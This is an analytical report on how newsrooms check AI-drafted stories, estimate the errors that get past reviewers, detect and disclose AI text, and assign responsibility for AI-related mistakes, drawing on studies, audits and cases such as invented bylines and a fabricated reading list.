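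Some faults are visible only across many stories. In Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, gives the example of a translation tool that uses male pronouns too often. An editor can't detect this from one text, but the pattern shows up across 10,000. Testing a sample before launch does little good, however, if the newsroom ignores the result. Semafor's *‘Iterate through’* reports that the Washington Post launched an AI-made podcast with errors in it despite its own internal tests.

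### VG and Bergens Tidende

The best recent figures on how long human review takes come from Norway. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked three news organisations what it takes to check AI output. None had measured this, so the times below are an editor's estimates. Trattner has ties to all three organisations. Schibsted Media, which owns the newspapers VG and Bergens Tidende, helps fund Trattner's research centre at the University of Bergen, as does Bergens Tidende itself. The third organisation, the small local paper Fjell-Ljom, is preparing a grant application with Trattner.

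VG, Norway's largest newspaper, publishes roughly 200 new articles a day. For each one, a language model suggests a headline, search terms and other details. A second model checks the suggestions before any journalist sees them. Across all newsrooms using the system, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts in October 2026. A journalist then checks the suggestions that pass, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

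The rejection rate doesn't measure how accurate the second model is. Out of 600 attempts, it would reject about 100, some of which may have been fine, and pass 500, some of which may have been wrong. Editors would have to check a sample from each group to measure its accuracy. The second model still clearly reduces the number of bad suggestions that journalists have to read.

Bergens Tidende does not currently allow AI to write its stories. Reporters there publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, and AI writes a short version of each finished story. The paper's development editor gave these estimates:

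| Task | Estimated time per story |
| --- | --- |
| Reporter writes the short version by hand | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Reporter checks the AI's short version | A few seconds to 2 minutes |
| Editor checks it as well | 1 to 2 minutes |

If writing takes four minutes and the reporter's check takes one, AI saves three minutes per story, or 45 to 60 minutes a day for the whole paper. That assumes an editor would also have read a story written by a person. If the editor's check is extra work and takes a minute and a half, the saving halves to between 22 and 30 minutes a day. With the least favourable estimates, three minutes for writing and two for each check, the AI version takes a minute longer per story.

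The development editor guesses that about one short version in ten needs fixing, usually because the grammar is clumsy or it leaves out what the reporter considers the main point. Hallucinations "almost never" occur, and the paper knows of no critical mistake published this way, though it could only know of mistakes that somebody noticed. Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted Media, told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common", but she was speaking about AI-generated content in general. Trattner suggests that summarising a finished story may produce fewer errors than other tasks, or that reporters may spot errors faster in their own material, but can't say which matters more.

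### Why the reporter checks fastest

A reporter who covered the Northbridge council meeting can read the sentence "Mercer Grant's waste has reached two of Northbridge's wells" and know at once that the mayor only feared this had happened. A colleague has to find the relevant passage in the article or the minutes and compare it with the sentence. Just reading a 600-word article takes about two and a half minutes at an ordinary speed, longer than the reporter needs for the whole check.

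Trattner contrasts this with office work, where people often check material that someone else produced and must first work out what it should say. In a survey of 3,200 employees by the software company Workday, rework used up nearly 40% of the time that AI had saved. Trattner acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because those employees were reporting on longer documents.

Norwegian journalists had the same difficulty when they worked outside their own subjects. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) examines how newsrooms used generative AI during the country's 2025 parliamentary election. Staff who made quizzes said that checking facts on unfamiliar subjects took a lot of time and that the AI tools' errors were hard to detect.

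The reporter's check is fast but not always accurate. McClatchy, an American newspaper group, has a tool that turns its journalists' stories into versions for different audiences. In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee used it on a story about sexual assault allegations against a congressman, and one sentence in the new version mixed up the experiences of different women. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that the original story's reporters reviewed the new version and missed the error. McClatchy said that an editor had found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses a statement came from. A reporter who already knows which woman said what may read the right meaning into a muddled sentence, so a second reader with the notes can be useful on such a story.

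Other newsrooms separate reporting from checking on purpose. Cleveland.com has an AI rewrite desk so that reporters can spend more time reporting. Its editor, Chris Quinn, has suggested staffing the desk with reporters straight out of college, who would learn what makes a good story, according to CJR. They would also check drafts about meetings they had not attended, in a city they might not know well.

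### How well people catch errors in AI drafts

Few experiments have measured how many errors journalists find in AI drafts. The closest study of a newsroom at work is *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025). For 14 weeks, five journalism students used a tool based on GPT-4 to turn web articles into scripts for short videos. An editor reviewed all 26 videos they made and approved 16. The students typically rewrote about half of each script, but they still accepted meaningless phrases and overly cheerful language. Two professional television journalists did the same in a shorter trial.

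Wang and colleagues attribute this to the journalists being new to making this kind of video. Although they knew news, they treated the AI as the expert and deferred to suggestions that read smoothly. The study had too few participants to estimate an error rate, but it suggests that experience in journalism won't protect people who are reviewing an unfamiliar kind of work.

Hospitals, where doctors also review drafts written by software, have better figures on human review. *For the record*, a review of research on software that drafts medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were particularly hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

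*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a case in which a model's draft contained one invented item, a record that staff had put on a splint and a dressing. Five of the six doctors who edited the draft deleted the false entry, and the least experienced doctor left it in.

People also tend to trust AI more than they should. The Reuters Institute cites a 2026 working paper by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School. In three studies with 1,372 participants, people adopted AI answers even when the researchers had deliberately made them wrong, and having the AI raised their confidence whether or not its answers were right. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". The problem is older than language models. Writing about CNET, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed to research showing that drivers of partly automated cars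 became complacent when they were supposed to monitor the system.

### Counting the errors that get through

The number of errors that reach readers depends on three things: how many stories there are, how many of them contain an error, and what share of the errors reviewers miss. Take a newsroom that publishes 200 AI summaries a day, with one error in 10% of them and reviewers who miss 20% of the errors:

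200 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 4 published errors a day

The 10% figure is Bergens Tidende's guess at the share of summaries that need fixing, though most of those fixes are minor. The 20% figure is an assumption, and is somewhat worse than the medical reviewers' result.

Doubling the output to 400 summaries doubles the published errors to eight, even if the tool and the reviewers are as accurate as before. The reviewers will probably miss a larger share of the errors, though, because the same people now have half as long for each summary. If they miss 30%, the number of published errors rises to 12 (400 × 0.10 × 0.30), three times as many as before the output doubled.

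A second reviewer who also missed 20% of errors, independently of the first, would leave only 0.8 errors a day (4 × 0.20). In practice, more would probably remain, because two people with similar training tend to miss the same things. Suppose that 16 of the day's 20 errors are obvious, such as a wrong weekday, and four are subtle, such as an opinion restated as fact. The first reviewer misses 5% of the obvious errors and 80% of the subtle ones, which comes to 20% overall.

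| Stage | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the drafts | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| After the first reviewer | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 |
| After a second reviewer with the same weakness | 0.04 | 2.56 | 2.6 |
| After a second reviewer who misses 20% of each kind | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.8 |

Both of the possible second reviewers would miss 20% of the errors in the original drafts. The one who shares the first reviewer's weakness removes about a third of the errors the first reviewer left, while the other removes four fifths. This more effective reviewer could be someone who reads the source document before the summary. Catching errors of interpretation requires that kind of reader because, as Hagar and colleagues point out, these errors sound plausible and fit what people expect.

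The hospital study contains an example of shared blind spots. Its researchers checked 50 AI drafts and found six facts missing. They then checked 36 notes that six doctors had written by hand about the same cases, and 21 of them (58%) left out the same fact as the AI draft. The researchers reasonably conclude that these facts were not very important. But a doctor who would not have written a fact down is also unlikely to notice that it is missing from a draft.

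Errors in published news suggest that review often fails or never takes place. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of 100 articles that detection software had classed as AI-generated, and in 5 of 100 that it had classed as human-written.

### Can a model find the errors first?

VG's approach depends on one model detecting another model's errors. In June 2026, researchers at Nikkei, the Japanese business news publisher, tested a harder version of that task on newspaper text. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) began with 234 corrections that Nikkei had printed between 2020 and 2023. Of these, 121 concerned a wrong word, most often a name, 79 concerned a wrong number, date or unit, and 30 required rewriting a whole phrase.

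The researchers then planted similar errors in 1,100 test texts made from Nikkei articles and left another 100 unchanged. When they changed a name or number, they changed every mention of it so that the text did not contradict itself. They asked models to mark the wrong words without looking anything up.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best, with a precision of 78.7%, a recall of 38.8% and an F1 of 52%. The words it marked as wrong usually were, but it missed about three fifths of the wrong words. It was better at catching errors that clashed with the surrounding text, wrong units and misplaced zeros. Some of these errors can be noticed without knowing the correct figure, such as a statement that the heaviest person on record weighed 635 grams.

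On 147 of Nikkei's real errors, the F1 fell to 16.9%. Iwamoto and colleagues attribute this to the background knowledge that real errors require and to their more complex patterns. The F1 probably also fell because these errors had already got past Nikkei's reporters and editors, who would have removed the easy ones before publication. A model that runs after human editing therefore has to find the errors that are hardest to see. VG's second model runs before human editing, so it can catch the easy ones too.

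The test also gave the model no sources. VG's checker can in principle compare a suggested headline with the article beneath it, so Nikkei's scores are a poor guide to how well VG's checker works. The scores do show why it is risky to assume an article is correct because a chatbot, given only the text, found nothing wrong.

A model that has the source may still compare a story with it carelessly. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) describes a test in which researchers summarising a set of documents put deliberate errors into their table of extracted facts, then asked a model to check it. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed swaps of whole rows or columns, which put facts under the wrong document or heading, and it cited page numbers in support of the misplaced entries. A newer model would probably do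 better, but an editor who sees a page number beside each fact has good reason to think the check is complete, and would discover otherwise only by opening the page.

Models also differ in which errors they miss. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) tested how well they find errors in summaries of conversations. GPT-5 was good at finding omissions and distorted viewpoints, but somewhat weaker at spotting information that wasn't in the conversation and remarks credited to the wrong speaker. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on those last two and on events in the wrong order, but had trouble with other kinds of error. A second model, like a second human reviewer, is most useful if its weaknesses differ from the first one's.

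### Fifty stories a day

On October 8, 2026, one writer published at least 52 articles on the business news site Quartz. The subjects included dog breeds, the energy sector, drug research, share prices and cybersecurity. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, estimates that the writer produces about 20,000 words a day, mostly rewritten from other sources with heavy use of AI.

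Publishing 52 articles in an eight-hour day leaves about nine minutes each for choosing a subject, producing the text, checking it and publishing it. Reading the 20,000 words once takes nearly an hour and a half. The fact-checkers in Thomson and Reiter's basketball study needed up to 30 minutes to check 300 words. At that pace, checking Quartz's daily output would take 33 hours. Those stories were full of statistics, and comparing a rewrite with a single press release is quicker, but even five minutes per article adds up to more than four hours. Unlike reporters at Bergens Tidende, someone who rewrites other people's reports also doesn't know from experience what happened.

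In the Reuters Institute's *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties*, Nick Lichtenberg, who writes AI-assisted stories for Fortune, called it "a journalist's dream" to have machines quickly gather material for a reporter to check. That description is fair when the reporter spends the saved time on checking. If an employer instead raises the daily story target, reporters publish more stories with less time to check each one, which is how the newsroom in the earlier calculation went from four published errors to 12.

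Short texts need checking too. The Daily Beast, an American news site, tried using AI to write "cheats", its name for 150-word news summaries. It put safeguards in place, but an error got through (Arana, 2026, *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*). An editor can read 150 words in under a minute, but verifying them takes longer because a summary of that length may hold ten or more facts and none of the surrounding detail that would make a wrong one look odd.

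### When nobody does the check

A check also fails when people skip it. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of the errors in the stories they read and never open 10% of the stories. They then miss 28% of all errors (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20), which raises the first newsroom's four errors a day to 5.6.

In May 2025, the Danish newspaper Politiken published a faulty fact box, although it required a person to check and approve all such text. It admitted in a correction that this had not been done properly. According to Tobitt, the newspaper also linked the errors to tests of new tools based on its archive, but its editor-in-chief, Amalie Kestler, blamed an open AI tool. Kestler denied that the paper had moved too fast and said it had run many tests before introducing anything. Testing the approved tool could not have prevented this error, because the text came from a different tool.

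Material from outside suppliers can also go unchecked. That same month, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list that included books that don't exist. A freelancer had made the list with AI for King Features, which supplies material to newspapers, and the Sun-Times's own editors didn't review it before it ran.

Politico left human review out of its AI product by design. According to the journalists' union that brought the case, an arbitrator found that the site placed AI-written live summaries high on its homepage without human editing and left factual errors uncorrected. Press Gazette reports that a second tool produced 500-word reports citing Politico journalists' work, also without editorial review.

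Newsrooms can use software to enforce a check instead of relying on staff to follow a policy. A publishing system could block any fact box until a named person other than its author has approved it. The approval wouldn't show whether that person had opened the sources. The step would also have to cover every fact box, because otherwise the system would miss text pasted in from a chatbot.

### Strain on reviewers, and checks built into tools

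The Reuters Institute interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics from 13 countries in 2026 for *From guidelines to architecture*. Almost all the newsrooms regarded human oversight as their main safeguard, and several said it was under strain. Sannuta Raghu, head of AI at the Indian news site Scroll, said that having to go over AI-assisted text "with this fine-tooth comb" was tiring out staff, who would once have been comfortable publishing similar material. Annika Ruoranen, who previously led responsible AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, said the extra work fell on middle managers who were already overloaded.

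Scroll responded by limiting how much AI-assisted output it expects staff to review. With such a limit, the number of stories depends on the time available to check them, whereas a daily target makes editors fit their checking to the number of stories. At two minutes each, 200 summaries take one editor six hours and 40 minutes. An editor who can stay attentive for two hours a day can properly review only 60, so the newsroom needs more editors or fewer summaries.

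Heavy use of AI may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. *The GenAI Catch-22* argues that newsrooms rely on human expertise to catch AI errors, but that journalists may lose this expertise if they stop doing the work themselves. The argument draws on a 1983 paper about industrial automation. It concerns the long run, and nobody seems to have measured such a decline in newsrooms yet. A newspaper could try to guard against it by having reporters write some of their summaries by hand, which Bergens Tidende estimates takes three to five minutes each.

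The Reuters Institute concludes that newsrooms should design systems that don't depend on people catching every error. Fjell-Ljom's editors reached a related conclusion after testing AI on hundreds of stories. Vold (2026) argues in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* that a good model isn't enough and that the newsroom has to control the whole workflow.

Raghu's own design, the News Atom, starts with the article and labels each sentence with where the information came from, who said it and the editorial context. The mayor's remark about the wells would carry the labels "Lindqvist", "fear" and "council minutes". If an AI summary stated as fact that the waste had reached the wells, a program could detect that the speaker was missing and hold the sentence back. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for news organisations, is exploring with Raghu whether the idea could become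 a shared standard.

Labels like these would help reviewers catch the errors they find hardest, such as opinions restated as facts, and editors would not have to reopen the minutes for every summary. But a person or program must first label each sentence correctly. If a hurried reporter marks the mayor's fear as a fact, every summary of the article can repeat the mistake and still pass the check.

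## Labels, bylines and what readers make of them

Readers see the finished story but not the checks behind it, so they depend on the publisher to tell them whether software wrote it. Some publishers use a special byline or put a note on the story. Others describe their use of AI only on a general policy page, and many tell readers nothing. Tobitt's list of AI mistakes in journalism has examples of each:

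| What readers get | Example | What they still don't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A desk byline | "Cleveland.com Express Desk", whose profile mentions AI tools and staff review | What AI did in this story |
| A note on the story | Elle Belgium's notice that AI generated the text and the editorial team then reviewed it | Who reviewed it, and against what |
| A policy page | The Wall Street Journal's account of its AI uses, such as summaries and translation | Whether AI played a part in this story |
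| Nothing | A Wall Street Journal opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller | That AI helped to write it |

Druckenmiller's August 2026 piece in the Journal did not tell readers that he had used AI. He confirmed it in an interview, and the Journal defended the article as his genuine opinion. Less than two weeks earlier, the Financial Times had put a note at the top of a column by Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard professor, to disclose that AI had condensed a longer draft of it.

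### An audit of 1,528 newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, an October 2025 audit by Jenna Russell and colleagues, provides the best estimate of how often newspapers fail to tell readers about AI use. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June 15 and September 15, 2025. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text came from a language model, classed 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of AI and human writing, for a total of 9.1%.

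Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It flagged 8.0% of articles in English and 31.0% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. At The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, it flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of other articles. Guest contributors wrote most of the flagged opinion pieces, and the papers' veteran columnists wrote almost none.

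The researchers then checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for any mention of AI and found it in seven articles. Readers could rarely have consulted the newspaper's AI policy instead, because 186 of the 200 papers had no public policy. Twelve had one that allowed AI, and two had one that prohibited it.

Labels are so rare that readers can infer almost nothing from the absence of one. Out of 1,000 articles, Pangram would flag 91 as containing AI text. If 3.5% of those carry a label, as in the sample, about 3 are labelled and 88 are not. The absence of a label therefore lowers the chance that an article contains AI text only from 9.1% to 8.8%, or 88 of the 997 unlabelled articles.

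The audit covers only American newspapers, but Greece seems to have the same problem. According to the Digital News Report 2026, which iMEdD Lab quotes, disclosure "remains the exception" there, although a journalists' union in Athens has had an AI code of ethics since 2025.

### What a detector's mistakes do to the estimate

All the audit's figures depend on Pangram, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes it. The main worry is false positives, meaning human-written articles that the detector flags as AI. Pangram's makers report a false-positive rate of 0.001% on news, and an outside study found 0.08%. Russell and colleagues also ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when almost nobody could have written them with ChatGPT. It flagged five, a rate of 0.10%.

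Pangram flagged 17,059 articles in the main collection. The table shows how many of those flags would be wrong at different false-positive rates, assuming the detector missed no AI text.

| False-positive rate | Human-written articles flagged | Share of all flags | True share of articles with AI text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001% | 2 | Under 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.10% | 170 | 1% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 1,700 | 10% | 8.2% |
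| 5% | 8,900 | 52% | 4.4% |

At the rates found for Pangram, false positives barely change the total, but they matter more where AI text is rare. In 10,000 non-opinion articles from the three national papers, Pangram would flag 71. At a false positive rate of 0.10%, people would have written about 10 of those, so about one flag in seven would be wrong. The test that produced this rate also included opinion pieces, and a formulaic weather report may be easier to mistake for AI text.

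False positives also limit what we can conclude about a particular newspaper. If 1% of flags are wrong, about two of the 200 articles in the disclosure check had no AI text. Two of the 200 papers prohibit AI, and the flags alone don't prove that anyone at either paper broke the rules.

A second detector gives a further reason for caution about single articles. The researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated and 500 that it had classed as human. GPTZero disagreed about 108 of the first group and 10 of the second. If those proportions held for the whole collection, including the mixed articles that this test left out, GPTZero would have flagged about 9.0% of it:

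9.1% × 392 ÷ 500 + 90.9% × 10 ÷ 500 = 9.0%

That is almost exactly Pangram's total, but the two programs would give different results for more than a fifth of the articles Pangram flagged. Detectors are therefore much better at estimating how common AI text is than at determining whether a particular reporter used it.

An AI detector classifies the final wording, so even a correct flag doesn't show whether the writer asked AI for an argument or asked it to shorten their own. According to Tobitt, Pangram judged Druckenmiller's article to be 100% AI and Hausmann's to be 79%. Druckenmiller denied that AI had written the whole article and said he had rejected some of its suggestions. Hausmann had started from a longer draft.

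### Whether readers can tell without a label

People seldom recognise AI text without cues or experience, according to Russell and colleagues' summary of earlier experiments. Two of the studies they cite date from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and language models have become far more fluent since. But in a separate 2025 study, three of the same researchers found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing detect AI text accurately.

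Most cases of AI use that readers catch involve text left over from a chatbot's reply, and an editor who deletes that text removes the only obvious clue. In July 2026 the British news site Bristol Live published a Facebook post that ended with an offer to write alternative headlines, and users pointed it out in the comments. A Telegraph article in May contained a suggestion for two extra subheadings.

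Subtler signs are less dependable because plenty of people write that way themselves. Tobitt reports that the editors of The Grind, a Toronto magazine, came to distrust drafts that were "too neat, too vague", used American spelling and had many dashes. The editors learned more by asking the writers about their sources, since some then gave fake telephone numbers.

In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries, only 15% said they often or always suspected that a news outlet had used AI without labelling it. The figure was 30% in Argentina, 17% in the United States and about 10% in Japan and the European countries.

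### What a label does to trust

Researchers typically measure a label's effect by showing everyone the same story and telling a randomly chosen group that AI wrote it. The groups otherwise differ only by chance, so any gap in their ratings that is too large for chance to explain must come from the label.

The size of the groups matters when comparing readers' trust. Suppose 500 people read the model's report on Northbridge Town's invented 2–1 win with an AI label, and another 500 read it without one. In the first group, 54% trust the report, compared with 60% in the second. Chance alone could produce a gap of about six points between groups of this size, so the result would be weak evidence that the label lowered trust.

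Published experiments generally find that labeling news as machine-written lowers its credibility. Russell and colleagues cite 2022 work by Longoni and colleagues in which readers judged identical content differently once they knew its source. They also cite 2025 papers by Toff and Simon and by Lee and colleagues in which disclosing machine authorship made news seem less credible. But Gallegos and colleagues found in 2025 that labels often don't make a text less persuasive. A label might therefore reduce an honest publisher's credibility without doing much to protect readers from a misleading argument.

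Mattis and de Vreese reviewed 127 publications and conclude that people generally want newsrooms to disclose AI use. They say disclosure could in theory build trust but warn that it may backfire. Attitudes differ with people's politics and their experience of AI, so the same note may reassure some readers and put off others.

In Pew Research Center surveys, most Americans say it is important to be able to recognise AI-generated material. But 56% would have less confidence in a news article if they knew that AI had written it, according to a Pew survey that Russell and colleagues cite. This gives publishers a reason not to label AI-drafted stories. If two sites run equally accurate ones and only one site labels them, that site loses trust.

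Readers may have good reason to trust AI-labelled articles less. The audit found hallucinated claims far more often in articles classed as AI-generated than in those classed as human-written. A reader who knew only that an article was in the first group would be right to trust it less, even though the researchers found no such claims in most of that group. But very few of the audited newspapers labelled their AI text, and those that do may also check it more carefully. If so, their stories deserve more trust than the average AI-generated article in the audit.

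### The 2026 survey

The latest large survey, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), covers nine countries and suggests that readers aren't growing more comfortable with automated news. YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each country between August 14 and September 28, according to a summary on the research-notes site fg-zettelkasten, *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026).

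*AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that, on average across nine countries, 12% of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by AI and 19% with news made by AI with some human oversight. For news made entirely by people, the figure was 67%, according to fg-zettelkasten. The 2025 survey, which covered six of the nine countries, found 12%, 21% and 62% respectively. The institute treats differences of two points or less as meaningless, so the first two figures are effectively unchanged.

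Over the same year, the share of people who had used generative AI to get information in the past week rose from 24% to 38%. Simon reports that 72% of those who used it for news trusted the answers. This is consistent with the low comfort with AI-made news because the two figures describe different groups. Only 9% of people in the six countries with earlier data used AI for news, and they presumably chose it because they already found it useful.

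Abu-Fadel adds that people were especially uncomfortable with AI in commentary and opinion. At the three national papers in the audit, Pangram found AI text most often in opinion pieces, and it was usually unlabeled.

### More detailed labels

One proposed way out of the dilemma is to tell readers more. Here are three possible notes for the Northbridge match report:

1. "AI was used in this story."
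2. "AI drafted this story from match data, and an editor reviewed it."
3. "AI drafted this story from match data. Sam Hale compared the names, score and times with the league's record."

The first note is true of almost any article whose author used a spelling checker based on a language model. In the 2025 survey, 55% of respondents were comfortable with AI correcting spelling and grammar and 53% with translation, but only 30% with AI rewriting a story for different audiences and 19% with artificial presenters or authors. A reader who sees the first note may assume that AI was used in the way they like least. The Saturday Paper, an Australian weekly, avoided this by disclosing that a contributor had made "limited use of ChatGPT for research and as a thesaurus".

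The second note adds human review, which seems to help only a little. Comfort with AI-made news was 9 points higher in 2025 and 7 points higher in 2026 when people supervised it. Comfort rose much more, to 43%, when a person led the work and AI helped. Respondents answered questions about news in general and saw no labels, but their answers suggest that readers care more about who reported and wrote a story than about who approved it. If so, a detailed note should raise comfort most on AI-assisted stories, where a publisher can truthfully say that a journalist did the reporting and writing.

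Readers also have to believe a note that says a journalist checked the story. The Reuters Institute found that in 2025 only 33% of respondents thought journalists always or often checked AI output before publishing it. The figure was 57% among people who strongly trusted the news and 19% among those who strongly distrusted it. A promise of review is therefore likely to convince mainly readers who already trust the news.

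Some readers who doubt such labels may be right. In June 2025 the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Ventures Media, which publishes Elle, Marie Claire and Forbes in Belgium, about articles published under the names of journalists who didn't exist. An executive said the company was testing articles "entirely created by AI" that nobody had editorially reviewed. The articles later carried a disclaimer that the editorial team had reviewed and edited them. The company may have started reviewing them by then, but readers had no way to find out.

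The third note names a person and describes a specific check, so readers know whom to ask if the score is wrong. The Media Copilot, a site about AI in journalism, already does some of this. Abu-Fadel's article on the 2026 survey has an AI byline, names its human editor and explains that AI drafted the text before it was edited. But one sentence refers to something "the supplied source" doesn't address. Readers can't tell which source that is, and the phrase is probably left over from the model's draft. Naming an editor shows who is responsible for such mistakes but doesn't prevent them.

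The third note also takes more work, because somebody has to record what they checked. If Sam Hale read the story only for style, the newsroom can't honestly use it. This helps readers, since a publisher can add the first two notes to every story automatically. An experiment could test whether the third note would win back the trust that a plain AI label loses, by showing each note to a different group and no note to a fourth.

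### Invented authors and borrowed names

A byline is also a kind of label. It names a particular person as responsible for the story, so a false byline is worse than a missing AI note.

Sports Illustrated's website published product reviews under the names of people who didn't exist. In November 2023 Futurism found one reviewer's photograph for sale on a site that sells AI-generated portraits. The magazine's publisher, Arena Group, blamed a supplier, AdVon Commerce, which said that people had written the reviews under pen names. Two of Futurism's sources said that AI had generated the content, but the bylines were false in either case.

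Brown Brothers Media did the same thing on a much larger scale. Futurism reported in September 2026 that the company had bought sites such as VegOut and Space Daily, laid off dozens of writers and published huge numbers of AI-generated articles under invented names. The company's Justin Brown admitted that before May its contributor bylines "did not identify real people" and that some biographies had listed false credentials.

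The company now uses bylines such as "VegOut Editorial Team" and says that human editors review and approve the articles. A team byline is more honest than an invented reporter's name, but Futurism found it on personal essays that still seemed to be entirely AI-generated. The byline doesn't tell readers whose experience those essays describe. Futurism also found real people credited with an implausible number of stories a week.

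In September 2026 Kaitlin Durbin, who covers local government for Cleveland.com, discovered that the site had published an article under her name while she was on her honeymoon. She had neither written nor reviewed it. The site changed the byline to "Cleveland.com Express Desk" and added a note that her name had appeared "in error". Before the change, anyone with a complaint about the article would have taken it to Durbin, who knew nothing about it, and any mistake in it would have damaged her reputation.

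In other cases the publisher is deceived too. A supposed freelance writer called Margaux Blanchard sold articles to Wired, Business Insider and several other publications. Wired published its story in May 2025 and removed it soon afterwards, after Blanchard made an unusual request for payment. It later concluded that the story was an AI fabrication and admitted that neither a fact-checker nor a senior editor had gone over it properly. The others took down their articles that August, after the editor Jacob Furedi received a suspicious pitch and alerted Press Gazette. Business Insider then investigated its other first-person essays and removed 38 in total over doubts about who wrote them or whether they were true.

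An AI label could not have helped Blanchard's readers, because the editors didn't know one was needed. A detector might have flagged the articles, but the cases that Tobitt describes usually came to light through ordinary checks on the writer. In April 2026, the Mississippi Free Press had already published a column when it noticed that the name on the columnist's invoice didn't match the byline. Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at The Local in Toronto, checked the freelancer Victoria Goldiee's earlier articles before publishing anything by her. He contacted people she had quoted, and they denied having spoken to her. Four publications then removed her work.

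## Who answers for an error: corrections, newsroom rules and law

A byline usually names one person, but several organizations may help produce an automated story. A supplier provides the data, a vendor's software turns them into text, and a syndicator may sell that text to newspapers whose own reporters and editors didn't work on it. When the story contains an error, each can blame another. The Sacramento Bee blamed its data source for a false report of a fire, Sports Illustrated's publisher blamed a contractor for invented reviewers, and ESPN blamed a person, not its AI, for a wrong headline.

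### The summer reading list

The summer reading list with invented books that the Chicago Sun-Times printed in May 2025 also ran in the Philadelphia Inquirer. It came from a supplement called "Heat Index", which the syndicator King Features, owned by Hearst, had supplied to a handful of American newspapers. Tobitt records what each party did:

| Who | Part in the error | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
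| Marco Buscaglia, freelancer | Made the list with AI and did not tell King Features | Called it "a really bad error on my part" |
| King Features | Supplied the list, despite a strict policy against AI-created content | Stopped working with Buscaglia |
| Chicago Sun-Times | Printed it without editorial review and without saying that another company had made it | Removed it from the digital edition and required outside material to meet its standards and carry a credit |
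| Philadelphia Inquirer | Printed it, in breach of its own AI policy | Began looking for better ways to vet supplements |

King Features and the Inquirer both had rules against this use of AI, but the rules failed because they depended on the freelancer admitting to it. Checking that the books existed would have worked no matter who wrote the list, and an editor could look up 15 books in a library catalogue at a minute each.

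King Features was in the best position to check the supplement, since one check there would have protected every newspaper that took it. But Sun-Times readers had no way of knowing that King Features was involved. They had bought the Sun-Times, so the paper owed them the correction, even if it had a good claim against its supplier.

The same reasoning applies to data and software. The data supplier can best explain a wrong figure, and the software vendor an unfilled field, but only the publisher chose to rely on both and can correct the article. A publisher can at least settle in advance who tests what. Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation for Spanish speakers in the United States, negotiated regular automated tests with the company that built its chatbot, according to the Reuters Institute. Factchequeado also runs its own tests every two weeks.

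### What newsrooms allow

Newsroom rules in 2026 differ most on whether AI may write text for publication.

| Organisation | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Financial Times | AI must not write articles or parts of them, except in exceptional circumstances that meet set conditions and have approval |
| The Wall Street Journal | AI may help with data investigations, summaries, translation and other work, and a journalist reviews the result before publication |
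| The New York Times | Staff may use AI to brainstorm headlines for search engines but not to write articles |
| Associated Press | Permitted uses include translation, summaries, transcription and content tagging |
| Ars Technica | No AI-generated material unless it is a labelled demonstration, and no AI extraction or summary of anything attributed to a named source |

Ars Technica added the rule on named sources after it published invented quotations. The rule covers paraphrases and descriptions of someone's views as well as direct quotations. It would have barred the AI summary that The New York Times printed as a quotation from Pierre Poilievre. It also bans some harmless uses, such as having a model find the relevant passage in a long transcript so that a reporter can copy the words by hand. But editors can enforce it by asking for the transcript or document behind any attributed statement,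 whereas they can't easily find out how a reporter composed a paragraph.

### Two opinion articles in August 2026

Two articles by outside contributors show how much a newsroom's rule on AI matters. The Financial Times left Ricardo Hausmann's column on President Trump's tariffs, which had been condensed with AI, online with a note that its code prohibits AI in the writing process. Stanley Druckenmiller, whose article in The Wall Street Journal criticised the US Treasury's plan to buy back bonds, said he now writes everything with AI "for the same reason I use a calculator".

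The Journal's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended the piece. His criteria were whether an article reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the standing to make it. He relied on the Journal's long relationship with Druckenmiller. The newspaper has published no AI rules for contributors.

If each article had run in the other newspaper, the responses would probably have been reversed. Druckenmiller's article would have broken the Financial Times's rule. Hausmann's would have met Gigot's test easily, because the argument was in his own draft before AI condensed it. Hausmann, who was publicly reprimanded, may well have relied on AI less than Druckenmiller, whose newspaper defended him.

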